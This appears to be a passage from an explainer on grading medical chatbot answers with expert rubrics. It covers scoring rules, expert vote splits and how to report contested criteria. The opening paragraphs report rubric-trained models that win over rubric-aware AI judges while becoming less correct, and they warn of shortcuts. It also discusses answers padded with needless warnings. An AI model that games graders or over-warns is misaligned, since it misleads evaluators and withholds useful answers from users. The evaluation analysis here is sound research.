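Training a chatbot on rubric scores can make the incentive stronger. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues used a good grader, AI judges that had the rubric preferred the trained model, while AI judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct, concise and relevant. Every criterion in the data added points, so the rubrics did not penalize unnecessary sentences. Mahmoud and colleagues report only a correlation between these results and longer answers with more claims.

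*Health-SCORE* (2026) provides evidence that rubrics don't always make answers longer. Its model's answers averaged 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) before training on rubric scores and 364 after. Training on human-written rubrics gave an average of 425. *Health-SCORE* warns that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts.

Meeting every criterion on one list may also barely raise an answer's score on another. When Skalnes and colleagues had a chatbot edit its answers to meet every criterion in one of three AI-written rubrics, the edited answers met at most 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. Two of the three rubrics produced no clear gain.

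Length is a crude measure of over-warning, since useful explanation also makes an answer longer and even a short answer may be mostly disclaimers. A more direct method would be to ask experts whether each warning is required, optional or better left out, and to deduct points for including one that most of them would leave out. A benchmark could then require the warning about the cold leg even if only a minority of experts considered it necessary, without also rewarding an answer for listing every rare disease of the legs.

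### Reporting the votes

A benchmark doesn't have to compress all of this into one number. Suppose a second chatbot answers the question about leg symptoms. It gives the emergency warning but misses one of the seven points that all five experts require:

| | First answer | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria that all five experts require | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Warning that three of the five require | Missing | Present |
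| Score by majority rule | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Score if only unanimous criteria count | 100% | 85.7% |
| Score weighted by support | 92.1% | 86.8% |

The answers tie under majority rule, although one of them omits a caveat that every expert wanted. Readers can see this in the first two rows and apply whichever rule they prefer.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for agreed and contested cases, which would help show whether a chatbot is really better or just matches the opinions of one group of physicians. Separating them would also help test automated graders, because a grader's verdict that contradicts five experts who agree is much stronger evidence of a mistake than one that matches two experts and contradicts three. Borgohain and Mariathas also recommend keeping every expert's verdict instead of a single "correct" label.

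Reporting separate results for agreed and contested criteria requires more votes than most benchmarks collect. Most HealthBench cases had only two graders, so nearly every split is one against one. If physicians in general are evenly divided on a criterion, two of them will agree half the time, and the benchmark would then wrongly count the criterion as agreed. Five physicians would all agree only 6% of the time. But five physicians would also split 41% of the time on a criterion that 90% of physicians support, so "contested" covers very different levels of disagreement. Publishing the actual vote, such as four to one or three to two, avoids this problem.

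The report could also count votes on whether the warning is required separately from votes on whether the answer contains it. For an answer that includes "get help quickly if things change", three of five experts might require the warning and two of five might find it present. Rewriting the criterion could settle whether that phrase counts as the warning, but not whether the warning is needed.

Developers might use a separate score for contested criteria as an excuse to ignore those criteria. To prevent this, the report could list each contested warning whose omission at least one expert thinks could cause severe harm, along with the vote and that expert's reason.
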